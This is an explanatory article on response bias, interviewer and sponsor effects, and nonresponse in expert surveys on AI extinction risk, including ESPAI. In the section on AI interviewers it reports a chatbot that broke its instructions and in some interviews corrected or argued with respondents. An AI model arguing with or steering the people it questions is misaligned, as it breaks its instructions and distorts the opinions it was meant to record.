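# Interviewer effects and response bias in expert surveys on AI risk

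## Who asks, who answers, and how an answer can be distorted

Expert surveys on AI risk ask people who build or study artificial intelligence how likely they think the technology is to do grave harm, including causing human extinction. Nobody can work out that probability from past cases, so specialists' judgements serve as the main evidence of what the field thinks, and often as evidence about the risk itself. Response bias occurs when recorded answers depart in a consistent direction from what respondents believe. An interviewer effect is a form of response bias in which the interviewer's identity or behaviour changes the answers. Survey researchers have studied these problems for about seventy years, mostly in surveys on subjects such as voting, drug use and race. Most of their concepts also apply to surveys on AI risk, but one of their best tools, checking answers against records, cannot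 be used there.

### The people who answer and the people who ask

Most of the evidence comes from three overlapping groups. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) questions the largest group, researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. Most of them do technical work that gives them no professional reason to think about extinction. The second group, AI safety researchers, has such a reason because they study how to keep advanced systems under human control or how to govern them. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett of people in AI safety and governance. Their median estimate of the probability of an AI-related catastrophe was about 10%, and individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. People enter the field partly because they are worried, so a high average among them is unsurprising and is little evidence of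 what everyone else thinks.

Employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models see the newest systems first and may also have the most to lose from a careless statement. Some still share their views publicly. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10% in a public post, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

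The people asking the questions are just as varied. University teams run surveys, and so do organisations known for their interest in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). AI Impacts, the Berkeley group behind ESPAI, is one of these organisations, although its 2023 survey team also included researchers at Bonn and Oxford. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, practised forecasters and the public for numerical predictions and later measures their accuracy, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr (2026) carried in Greek. Journalists also commission polls. The news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in October 2026, as the Romanian site Playtech.ro reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Employers question their own staff too, sometimes by questionnaire and sometimes in face-to-face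 interviews, where the interviewer may also decide on promotions.

### One answer, from belief to published number

A survey has coverage error when some of the people it is supposed to describe had no chance to answer. For example, an engineer at an AI company may worry about where AI is heading, but her view can be counted only if someone invites her to take the survey. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a study of researchers in AI safety and ethics, recruited from the attendees of one conference and from the research team's professional networks. It acknowledges that it reached too few industry researchers, given their influence.

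Our engineer then has to agree to take part. Nonresponse bias arises when people who do not take part would have answered differently from those who do. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked specialists about machines with human-level abilities. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." If many sceptics refuse, the respondents will be more alarmed than the field as a whole. A sponsor effect is a change in participation or answers caused by knowing who runs or pays for the survey. The engineer might delete an invitation from a group famous for warning about extinction but open the same invitation from a university.

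A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording, order or answer scale of questions that ask about the same thing. For example, an expert might answer 95% when asked how likely humanity is to survive advanced AI, but 10% when asked how likely it is not to survive. Each answer seems reasonable on its own, but they can't both be right because the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

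She also has to form a judgement, not just recall one. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) describe four steps that the psychologists Tourangeau and Rasinski had identified: people decide what the issue is, search their minds for relevant thoughts, combine these into a view, and fit the view to the available options. The questionnaire can interfere with every step. Zaller and Feldman cite a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans would admit communist reporters to the United States, but 73% would if the interviewer had first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. The earlier question presumably brought reciprocity to mind. Similarly, a question about AI agents that hack companies will prime our engineer to think about extinction differently than a question about new medicines would.

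Next she decides what to disclose, and several distortions can arise at this step. Social desirability bias is shading an answer towards what one thinks the listener or one's peers approve of, as when she says 2% because her colleagues laugh at "doomers". If she says 2% to a sceptical senior professor and 10% to a student, that is also an interviewer effect. A demand effect is shading an answer towards what one thinks the study is meant to find, as when she infers from the questions that the organisers expect alarm and reports a higher figure. *How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025) distinguishes this helpfulness towards a researcher's hypothesis, which experiments have generally found to be minimal, from a broader habit of reporting how one thinks one *should* have reacted, which is harder to rule out.

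A guarded answer is one that a person softens, makes vague or withholds because being candid could harm her. She might write "there are serious challenges" instead of "one in ten". She can also skip the extinction question and answer the rest, which is called item nonresponse. Duke University's *Tipsheet* (2020) warns that item nonresponse is normally higher on sensitive questions and that some people abandon the survey at that point. A strategic answer is one she chooses to influence what happens once the results are published. For example, she might write 30% because she wants legislators to act.

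*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) sets out four conditions that must all hold for a question's sensitivity to distort the answer. The respondent has an audience in mind, thinks it can work out her answer at least roughly, has an idea of which answer it prefers, and expects a bad consequence if she gives another. The audience can be any person or organisation, such as the interviewer, the sponsor, the press or an employer, and need not be present. The consequence can be embarrassment or something worse, so what is safe to say can differ from what is desirable to say. If any of the four conditions is missing, a direct question may work well. Our engineer's employer is an obvious audience, but if she truly believes it can never connect her with her answer, the second condition fails.

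Reporting can also distort an expert's answer. In the Cybernews poll, 30.4% of the researchers thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech.ro. A headline writer could accurately report this as "three in ten" or "nearly two thirds". The choice of average matters too. If nine engineers answer 1% and one answers 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. Summaries can also introduce errors. The bullet points above the L.A. Times article attribute the estimate of more than 10% to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and apply it to "this decade", but in the body of the article it is Hubinger's estimate and covers the next ten years.

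### The arithmetic of nonresponse

Of all these errors, nonresponse bias has the simplest mathematics. The average for a whole population is the average of those who answered and those who did not, weighted by the size of each group. Subtract it from the respondents' average and what remains is the error, in the form that the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, give for samples in which everyone has the same chance of selection:

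nonresponse bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' mean − nonrespondents' mean)

Suppose that 15% of the researchers invited reply, and that 40% of those who reply see at least a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Suppose also that only 30% of the others would have said so. The error is 0.85 × 10, or 8.5 percentage points: the survey shows 40% where the truth is 31.5%. (For a yes-or-no matter like this one, the mean is just the share who say yes.)

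A low response rate therefore signals a risk of error but doesn't prove that there is one. If nonrespondents hold the same views as respondents, the nonresponse error is zero at any response rate. A survey with a 60% response rate can have a larger error than one with 15% if its nonrespondents differ enough from its respondents. If 40% of respondents to the first survey say yes and only 10% of nonrespondents would have, the error is 12 points. But the survey doesn't measure how nonrespondents would have answered. Without any assumption about them, a 15% response rate with 40% saying yes is compatible with a true share anywhere between 6% and 91%.

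Researchers can sometimes use other data to learn about people who did not respond. In a large American health survey cited by the National Academies, people who missed an eye examination were 59% more likely to report poor or fair health than respondents to the main survey. *Tests for evaluating nonresponse bias in surveys* notes that assessing this bias typically requires an outside "gold standard" or detailed information about everyone invited. Lists of AI authors can supply facts such as country or seniority, but not opinions on extinction. Researchers also commonly compare early and late respondents, on the assumption that late respondents resemble people who never reply.

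Researchers can also follow up with nonrespondents directly. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 at random and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did, and all three expected human-level machine intelligence sooner than the mean of their group. This runs against the suspicion that sceptics had chosen not to respond, but it is weak evidence because 25 of the 28 still did not answer.

### Hidden, unformed and strategic answers

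Suppose the staff of a laboratory give a median extinction risk of 5% when their employer asks and 15% when an outside team asks anonymously. This gap has several possible explanations. The staff may believe the risk is about 15% and understate it to their employer. They may just as well have no settled number and answer honestly both times, thinking of the company's safeguards when they answer the employer and of how safeguards fail when they answer the outside team. Or they may want regulation and overstate the risk to the outside team because they expect the figure to reach legislators.

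All three cases produce the same data but need different corrections. If the staff were hiding a belief, 15% is closer to the truth. If they were trying to influence policy, 5% may be closer. If they formed the belief only when asked, neither figure reflects a belief they already held.

Blair and colleagues say their theory covers only beliefs that people hold but hide. They define the bias as the share of people who report a view minus the share who truly hold it. If 40% of a laboratory's staff think that the risk exceeds one in ten and a quarter of those conceal it, the survey shows 30% and the bias is −10 points. This definition makes sense only if each person has one true view to conceal. Where that holds, the bias is often modest. Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with indirect ones that mask individual answers, across thirty years of studies, and found biases typically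 below 10 points and close to zero in some fields. They found clearer evidence that people overstate their support for authoritarian regimes. We don't yet know whether laboratory staff resemble respondents in the studies that found little bias or in those that found more.

Many beliefs about AI risk are probably unformed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 10.3% of the conference authors in the 2023 ESPAI said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. People without a view still tend to give one when asked. *Fictitious issues revisited*, a study of questions about issues that do not exist, found that respondents work out what the question probably means and answer that, and that those who call themselves interested in politics do this more. Opinions formed on the spot are also unstable.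 Zaller and Feldman report that when interviewers asked the same Americans the same political questions six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer, and about 30% would have done so by chance. AI researchers know far more about AI than most voters know about foreign policy, but they can know how a model is trained without having already settled on a probability of extinction.

A change of answer between two conditions does not by itself show that anyone was insincere. In American politics, partisans who misstate plain facts in their party's favour may know better and be cheering for their side, or they may sincerely infer the answer from whatever the question makes salient. *How We Do Things with Surveys* treats the matter as unresolved. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports anonymous estimates of existential risk from AI that 89 people gave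 before and after an event at Harvard. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The first answers may still have been sincere. The speakers may have persuaded people or reminded them of things they already half believed, and since the poll was part of the programme, some people may have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted.

Researchers could distinguish hidden beliefs, unformed beliefs and strategic answers by changing one condition at a time. People hiding a belief should reveal it once they trust that nobody can identify them, and should give the same answer when the same trusted questioner asks again. If people haven't formed a belief, their answers should vary between interviews and with the order of the questions, even when the audience stays the same. Strategic answers should change with how people expect the results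 to be used. They can persist under anonymity, because respondents can still influence policy through the published total without being identified.

In practice, the motives to understate and to exaggerate AI risk occur together. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working there and at OpenAI, accused executives of being guarded in public. He wrote that they "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, as International Business Times reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", rejecting the opposite suspicion that talk of doom serves to advertise a powerful product. One former employee's account cannot establish how common either motive is.

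### What can stand in for a record

On other subjects, researchers have caught false answers by checking them against outside evidence. Blair and colleagues note that early American election studies overstated turnout by 10 to 15 points, and that in one review 30% to 70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use underreported it. Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, concluded from work of this kind that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and depends largely on the situation. Researchers can't check answers about extinction risk this way, because no record shows what an engineer actually believes. The outcome wouldn't help either, since extinction would leave nobody to check the forecast and survival would not prove a 10% estimate wrong.

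When experts' answers can't be checked against their true views, random assignment is the strongest substitute. Organisers can send half of a sample an invitation from a university and the other half the same invitation from a campaigning group. Any difference in answers larger than chance would produce comes from the sponsor. Such a difference shows that the sponsor matters, but not which half answered truthfully. If the sponsor also changed who replied, the two groups of respondents are no longer comparable.

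Researchers can compare audiences without an experiment by looking at what laboratory staff tell an outside researcher in confidence and what they tell the press or their managers. The interviewers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), who spoke to current and former scientists at leading AI companies, began each conversation by explaining how they would protect anonymity, which bears directly on the risk of speaking candidly. But such comparisons are imperfect because people who agree to an interview are not a random sample of a company's staff, and the questions and the news will usually differ between audiences.

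Surveys can encourage candour by rewarding it or, as with anonymity, by making it less risky. Paying for accurate forecasts can encourage care, but only on questions that resolve while the forecaster can still be paid, so it can improve forecasts of extinction only indirectly, if at all. A more fundamental objection, which *How We Do Things with Surveys* endorses, comes from Malka and Adelman, who argue that beliefs people reveal only under such incentives may not be the ones that guide their behaviour. An engineer who says 15% for a reward but 5% at work may well keep acting at work as though the figure were 5%.

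## Experiments on interviewers, sponsors and ways of asking

Researchers can measure how much the questioner matters by changing who asks, or how they ask, and keeping everything else the same. Most of the experiments relevant to AI surveys used people with no connection to AI. In these experiments, changing the interviewer has moved answers by more than 15 percentage points, while changing the named sponsor has usually moved them very little. Whether either result holds for AI researchers depends on what caused it.

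### Acquaintances and strangers

Stecklov, Weinreb and Sana (2015), in *Family Planning for Strangers*, randomly assigned women in a Dominican town to be interviewed by someone they knew, a stranger from the same town, or a professional from the capital. The team completed 1,207 interviews, and participation rates were similar for all three kinds of interviewer. The share of women who reported using modern contraception was 43% with acquaintances, 53% with local strangers and 64% with the professionals. The difference between acquaintances and local strangers could be due to chance, but the difference between locals and outsiders was too large for that.

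This gap doesn't show which answers were true, so the interviewers also read out the names of nine "famous" people, two of whom the researchers had invented. The researchers estimated that 22% of women claimed to know at least one invented person when a local asked, and 41% did when an outsider asked. Some women may have confused an invented name with a real one, but that should be equally common with both kinds of interviewer. Women seem to have wanted to appear worldlier to visitors from the capital. Using contraception can also look modern in the Dominican Republic, so the higher figures for contraceptive use were probably exaggerated. The exaggeration had limits, since women were no more likely to tell an outsider than a local that they never criticised anyone or never felt sad.

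The outsiders were also the only professional interviewers, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of unfamiliarity and experience. Stecklov and colleagues found no sign that an interviewer's age or occupation affected reports of sterilisation, but these are rough measures of professional skill. There were only six outsiders, so their individual manner may also have affected the result.

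### When the interviewer's identity matters

An interviewer's appearance affects answers most when it suggests which answers would please or offend. *Measuring Support for Women's Political Leadership*, a study of interviewers' gender in African surveys, cites evidence that an interviewer's headscarf can change what people say about gender equality. It also cites a finding that Africans are more likely to voice discriminatory attitudes towards other ethnic groups when the interviewer shares their ethnicity. There is little reason to expect a headscarf to affect answers about bus fares, since it doesn't suggest which answer the interviewer would prefer.

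Topics within a single questionnaire can differ in the same way. In a trial of HIV self-testing in Zambia, the organisers randomly assigned 16 interviewers to 965 female sex workers. According to *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers*, respondents reported more work-related violence and lower socioeconomic status to female interviewers than to male ones. On most topics, differences between interviewers accounted for over 15% of the variation in answers. The share was lower for background facts and simple questions, and highest for sexual behaviour, substance use, violence and psychological wellbeing.

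An interviewer's gender or race probably matters little when the question is about extinction from AI, because neither has an obvious link to the subject. A known opinion or affiliation is the nearest equivalent to the headscarf. If an interviewer has written a book warning of catastrophe, or works for a company racing to build more capable models, the respondent can guess which answer would be welcome. This is an inference from studies that did not ask about AI.

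*Explaining Interviewer Effects* (West and Blom, 2017) reviews research on how interviewers affect each stage of a survey, from listing the people who could take part, through contacting and recruiting them, to asking the questions and processing the data. The European Survey Research Association notes that many studies measure how interviewers affect participation, but fewer explain why.

### Why one interviewer is not enough

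Suppose that each recorded answer is the sum of three parts:

answer = μ + b + e

Here μ is the average that the population would give across all possible interviewers, b is the amount by which a particular interviewer pushes answers up or down, and e is everything particular to the respondent. The share of the variance due to interviewers, usually written ρ, is then

ρ = Var(b) / (Var(b) + Var(e))

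Now let k interviewers each question m randomly assigned people. The average of their answers has a variance of Var(b)/k + Var(e)/(km), because there are k separate interviewer errors but km separate respondents. If σ² is the total variance of a single answer, this can be rewritten as

variance of the average = (σ² / km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance that km independent answers would have. The second is how much that variance is multiplied because respondents share interviewers. Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, report that ρ ranges from 0.001 to 0.20 or more, with median values typically below 0.02. Even a ρ of 0.02 matters when each interviewer does many interviews. With 50 interviews each, the second factor is 1 + 49 × 0.02, or 1.98. A survey of 1,000 people then estimates the average about as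 precisely as 505 independent answers would, and its margin of error is about 40% wider than it would be if all 1,000 answers were independent.

The loss of precision is far greater in the Zambian data, where 16 interviewers questioned 965 respondents, about 60 each. At a ρ of 0.15, the variance of the average is nearly 10 times as large, so the 965 interviews give an average only about as precise as 100 independent answers would.

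In a study with one interviewer, ρ cannot be estimated, because estimating it requires comparing the averages that different interviewers obtain. The interviewer's effect is part of every answer, so the data cannot be used to separate it from μ. More interviews reduce the ordinary sampling error but not the interviewer's effect. Suppose that researchers' estimates of extinction risk have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The sampling error is about 4 points with 25 interviews and about 1 point with 400. With either number of interviews, the typical interviewer's effect is 2.8 points if ρ is 0.02 and 7.7 points if ρ is 0.15.

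Using two or three interviewers instead of one gives only a rough idea of interviewer effects. *The Perils of Straying from Protocol* describes a survey in which one male and two female interviewers got different results. In the pilot data, the two women differed from each other as much as either did from the man, which counts against gender as the natural explanation. With so few interviewers, researchers can't separate the effect of gender from that of personality or any other trait.

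A small ρ does not guarantee accurate estimates, because ρ measures only how much interviewers differ from one another. If ten interviewers from the same campaigning organisation all elicit estimates that are five points too high, their averages will agree and ρ will be close to zero. Olson and colleagues distinguish variance from bias, noting that traits an interviewer cannot vary, such as sex or age, typically bias the estimates. Interviewers' behaviour can also cause errors, they add, for instance when interviewers misread questions or ask leading follow-ups. Hiring more interviewers therefore helps only if they differ in relevant ways, which for a study of AI risk would mean including people with different known views on it.

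### The name on the invitation

A web questionnaire has no interviewer, but it still has a sponsor. In *The Impact of Partisan Sponsorship on Political Surveys*, Tourangeau, Presser and Sun (2014) reported three experiments that varied whether a political survey named a partisan sponsor. They found only minor effects in all three, although they had expected dramatic ones.

Less partisan sponsors seem to matter no more than partisan ones. Leeper and Thorson (2019), in *Should We Worry About Sponsorship-Induced Bias in Online Political Science Surveys?*, presented online surveys as the work of either a university or a marketing firm. Neither the stated sponsor nor people's past experience with surveys had a detectable effect on careless answering, attempts to please the researchers or socially desirable answers.

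These experiments are good evidence that respondents don't automatically adjust their opinions to suit a survey's named sponsor. A voter who tells a marketing firm what she thinks of a tax has little to gain or lose. Under Blair and colleagues' four conditions, she has an audience but probably expects no bad consequence from giving an answer it dislikes.

A sponsor can also change who takes part. *The effect of reassured anonymity and sponsor on mail survey response rate* (1996), a study of business people, found that the sponsor influenced whether they returned a questionnaire, and suggested that assuring them twice of their anonymity might raise returns. Response rates are a popular outcome in such experiments because they are easy to measure, but they may not reveal the most important error.

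A survey's sponsor can change who replies without changing the response rate. Suppose half the researchers in a field are worried about extinction. When a university sends them a questionnaire, 15% of the worried and 15% of the unworried reply. When an organisation known for warning about extinction sends the same questionnaire, 20% of the worried and 10% of the unworried reply. The overall response rate is 15% both times, but the worried make up half of the first set of respondents and two thirds of the second. To detect this effect, the organisers would have to compare the answers as well as the response rates, or at least what they know about the two sets of respondents.

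### Telephones, recordings and web pages

People are generally more willing to report things that reflect badly on them when there is no human interviewer. The clearest evidence comes from *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau, 2008), which checked recent university graduates' answers against university records. The researchers randomly assigned the graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system that played recorded questions, or a web questionnaire. Graduates on the web reported more sensitive information, and reported it more accurately, than those who spoke to an interviewer. Results for the automated telephone system fell in between.

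Without the records, the researchers would have had to assume that the less flattering answers were true. That assumption is reasonable for failed courses but much less safe for AI risk, where it isn't obvious whether a low or a high estimate is more embarrassing.

Opinions also differ by survey mode. ICMA's *social desirability bias and mode effect* describes a comparison by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. People who answered by telephone were 18 percentage points more likely than web respondents to say they were satisfied with their family life, and 14 points more likely to say gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination. These differences may not all be due to concealment, since a friendly conversation might make people feel better about their families.

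More private survey methods may lower participation. *Nonresponse error, measurement error, and mode of data collection* used alumni records to test whether methods that get more accurate answers also lose more respondents. A web survey can get truer answers than a telephone survey and still produce a worse average if it reaches a less representative group. An organiser comparing an emailed questionnaire with face-to-face interviews at AI companies faces the same problem, because the interviews may get more people to take part but make them more guarded.

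### AI interviewers

Chatbots can now ask follow-up questions without a human interviewer. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*. In December 2024, they questioned 2,243 American adults about immigration and tariffs, randomly dividing them into five groups. The first group only chose answers from a list. The second chose an answer and then explained it in response to the fixed prompt "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" The third chose an answer and then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to ask at most three follow-up questions. The fourth talked to the chatbot first and then chose an answer. The fifth only talked to the chatbot.

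People questioned by the chatbot wrote about 70 more words on immigration and 57 more on tariffs than those who got the fixed prompt, so their answers were more than twice as long. They also gave, on average, 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. Median completion time rose from under 7 minutes with the list alone to 14.5 minutes in the group that began with the chatbot, but satisfaction with the survey hardly fell.

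The conversations also changed some answers, and possibly the opinions behind them. On a seven-point scale, people who discussed immigration with the chatbot before choosing an answer were 0.35 points more favourable to letting undocumented immigrants stay than the other groups. There was no such shift on the tariff question. These respondents had also just read a line telling them that they had now "thought it through", which may explain part of the shift.

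Later in the survey, everyone who had chosen an answer chose again. Compared with the group that never explained its views, the share of people who changed their immigration answer was 13 percentage points higher after a chat with the chatbot and 6 points higher after the fixed prompt asking why. For tariffs, the increases were 8 and 3 points, and the 3-point increase could be due to chance.

Those who moved tended to move towards the ends of the scale. The chatbot raised the average distance from the midpoint by 0.064 points on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs. These are small changes. The larger is equivalent to about six people in a hundred moving one step further out while everybody else stayed where they were. The fixed prompt produced shifts of 0.057 and 0.024, though both could be due to chance. The university's summary, *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*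 (2025), reports the chatbot's figures but omits those for the fixed prompt, which makes the polarisation look more specific to AI than it was. Explaining a view may be enough to make it slightly more extreme, regardless of who or what asks for the explanation.

Austin and colleagues also found that the chatbot broke its instructions in about half the interviews, nearly always by asking two questions at once. More seriously, an automated check flagged it for correcting respondents in about 6% of interviews and for arguing with them in about 5%, though many of the flagged cases were harmless requests for examples. Newer models may do better. Human interviewers would also make mistakes, but their habits differ, whereas a fault in one chatbot can recur in thousands of interviews. In the variance formula, a single chatbot is therefore more like one interviewer with a very large workload than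 like many separate interviewers.

Analysing long answers also introduces errors. The researchers asked a language model to list people's main reasons and estimate how common each was. It listed sensible reasons but often misjudged how common they were. In one example, it rated concern for families as highly prevalent and the lack of a criminal record as moderately prevalent. When the researchers had each comment labelled separately, about 14% mentioned families and 49% mentioned criminal records. If a model summarises a hundred chatbot interviews with AI researchers, a claim such as "most were worried about loss of control" needs to be checked by counting the interviews that support it.

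The experiment doesn't show whether people disclose more to a machine than to a person, because no group had a human interviewer and few people need to hide their views on tariffs. The graduates who reported more on the web offer some support for the idea, but they filled in a form. A chatbot that asks for details may feel less private than a form, even without a human interviewer.

Using a language model may also introduce a new audience, the company that provides it. Austin and colleagues used OpenAI's models to analyse the conversations and noted that OpenAI didn't store the data or train on it. A voter might never think about this, but an OpenAI employee discussing whether the company's products could cause a catastrophe probably would, and she might reasonably want to know who can read the transcript before she answers.

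### From the public to experts

Experts' knowledge should protect them from some of these effects. An AI researcher is unlikely to change her account of how a model is trained because a different person asks. But the Zambian interviewers had the least influence on simple questions and background facts, and a question about the probability of human extinction doesn't fit either category. The 2023 ESPAI found that most AI researchers have not thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI. An interviewer's phrasing may influence specialists on that subject nearly as much as it influences voters on tariffs.

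Experts are also much more likely to know the sponsor. A marketing firm is just a name to someone taking an online political survey, but an invitation from an organisation concerned with existential risk may remind an AI researcher of its published arguments, its funders and people she has met. The small sponsor effects in political surveys are reassuring only if recognising the sponsor makes little difference, which those experiments were not designed to test.

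AI researchers may also have more at stake than the women in the Dominican town, who risked looking unsophisticated in front of a visitor they would probably never see again. A researcher can expect to meet an interviewer from her own field at conferences, and he may one day review her papers or sit on a hiring committee. It is therefore hard to say whether acquaintances would get franker answers from her, as they apparently did in the Dominican experiment. A colleague is harder to bluff than a stranger, and she may trust him more, but he is also better placed to repeat what she says to people whose opinion she cares about. Stecklov and colleagues argue that familiarity helps most in close-knit societies where people have little practice in confiding in strangers. AI researchers fit only part of that description, because their field is close-knit but they regularly answer questions from strangers.

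One experiment suggests that some academics ignore a survey's sponsor, at least when little is at stake. Pagell and Lusk, in *An Experimental Design to Test Sponsorship and Dating Effects*, sent a questionnaire about personal computers to all the faculty and MBA students at the Wharton School, an American business school. Half the questionnaires carried the library's return address and half carried a faculty address. Half also had a return date. The students responded significantly more often when they got both the faculty address and a date, but neither affected the faculty's response rate. However, both addresses belonged to the same university, the subject was harmless, and the test measured only how many people replied. The trial of logos and affiliations that AI Impacts ran for ESPAI is a closer parallel, because the invitations went to AI researchers and the subject included extinction.

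## Large surveys of AI researchers and who takes part in them

ESPAI produced the most widely quoted figure in this field, a median estimate of 5% for the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad. AI Impacts has run the survey four times, and each time most of the people it invited did not take part, so the figure may not represent AI researchers in general. AI Impacts has published enough about its recruitment for outsiders to work out how large a bias would have to be to change the result.

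### How ESPAI finds its respondents

AI Impacts invites everyone who has recently published at leading venues and whose address it can find, rather than picking experts by reputation or posting an open link. Up to 2022 it used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR, which brought the number of people invited to around 20,000. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two.

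The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the organisers kept it vague so that people would not accept or refuse because of their views on extinction. They also announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work. In 2022, the versions of the invitation that AI Impacts tried drew replies from 8% or 9% of people, and repeated reminders brought the total to about 17%. Reminders probably also reduce bias, since someone who replies only to the fourth email is likely to be less keen on the subject than someone who replies to the first. In the 2023 survey, 15% of those invited (2,778 people) answered at least one question.

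A list of authors misses people who don't publish. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the organisers of the 2024 survey think their sample has too few researchers from the companies building the most advanced models, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. ESPAI is therefore weak evidence about staff at those companies, even if it represents publishing researchers well.

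### What the respondents answered

Each respondent gets two kinds of question about catastrophe. In the first, they divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The outcomes range from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). In the second, they estimate the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". They see one of three versions of this question, chosen at random. The general version covers any future advances in AI, another covers only humans' failure to control advanced AI, and the third covers only the next 100 years.

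| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | somewhat above 15% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% on two questions, 10% on one |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% on three questions, 10% on one |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% on the general question |

Despite these medians, respondents generally considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, gives a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome and 20% for an extremely good one. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but Grace and colleagues report that nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

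AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports that it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. After removing people it had invited by mistake, which excluded 23% of the replies, it analysed the answers of 1,580. Removing people who don't belong in the sample is sensible, but AI Impacts has itself criticised a University College London survey for apparently excluding 20% of completed answers. In both cases, readers need to know why answers were excluded.

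The 2024 median answer to the general question was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions, 51% gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median on the general question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, but opinion may have changed much less. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump when only a few answers change. If 49 people in a hundred answer 10% or more and the other 51 answer 5% or less, with many at exactly 5%, the median is 5%. If two of the 51 raise their answers to 10%, the median becomes 10%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents had already answered at least 10%, depending on the question. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10% between the two surveys, so part of the increase could come from differences in who replied.

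### Why critics doubt the figures

The 2023 results attracted the most criticism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines that followed as variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which runs one of the six conferences, read the questions and declined to answer them. If many unworried researchers also declined, the survey would overstate how worried the field is.

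When Grace (2024) presented the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on an online forum, a reader called lilly wrote that many AI researchers seem unconcerned about the risks. These researchers may have ignored the invitation, lilly argued, and would probably have answered differently from those who took part.

Critics also point out that AI Impacts and its funders are concerned about existential risk, which could affect the results. The organisers might write questions or report results in a way that favours alarming answers, or researchers who share the concern might reply more often if they recognise the organisers.

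AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The University College London survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts recruited competently, but not that its sample is unbiased. The organisers' more detailed replies are more useful for judging bias.

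### People who began the survey

Some critics suspected that respondents had skipped the questions on extinction or left when they reached them. The published counts invited this suspicion. In 2022 the survey had 738 respondents, but only 149 answered one of the extinction questions and 162 another. The explanation is the random assignment. AI Impacts shows most questions to only 5% to 50% of respondents so that it can ask more of them without making the survey longer. Of the people who saw a given question in 2023, 96% answered it on average, and even the most-skipped question had answers from 90%. (These figures leave out demographic and free-text questions and follow-ups that only some people get.)

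Few people left early in 2023 either, and about 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page. AI Impacts also calculated a worst case, in which the 5% who left were the least worried people in the sample and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped their second question on extinction. The true medians would then be the values now at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles, both of which are still 5%. This convincingly answers the charge that people dropped out in disapproval.

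AI Impacts also argues that if sceptics disliked questions about extinction enough to refuse the survey, more of them would have dropped out when they met those questions unexpectedly. Few people dropped out, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. People who have already spent ten minutes on a survey and expect $50 at the end may well finish it even if they dislike the last page, while someone who has just opened it has less reason to stay.

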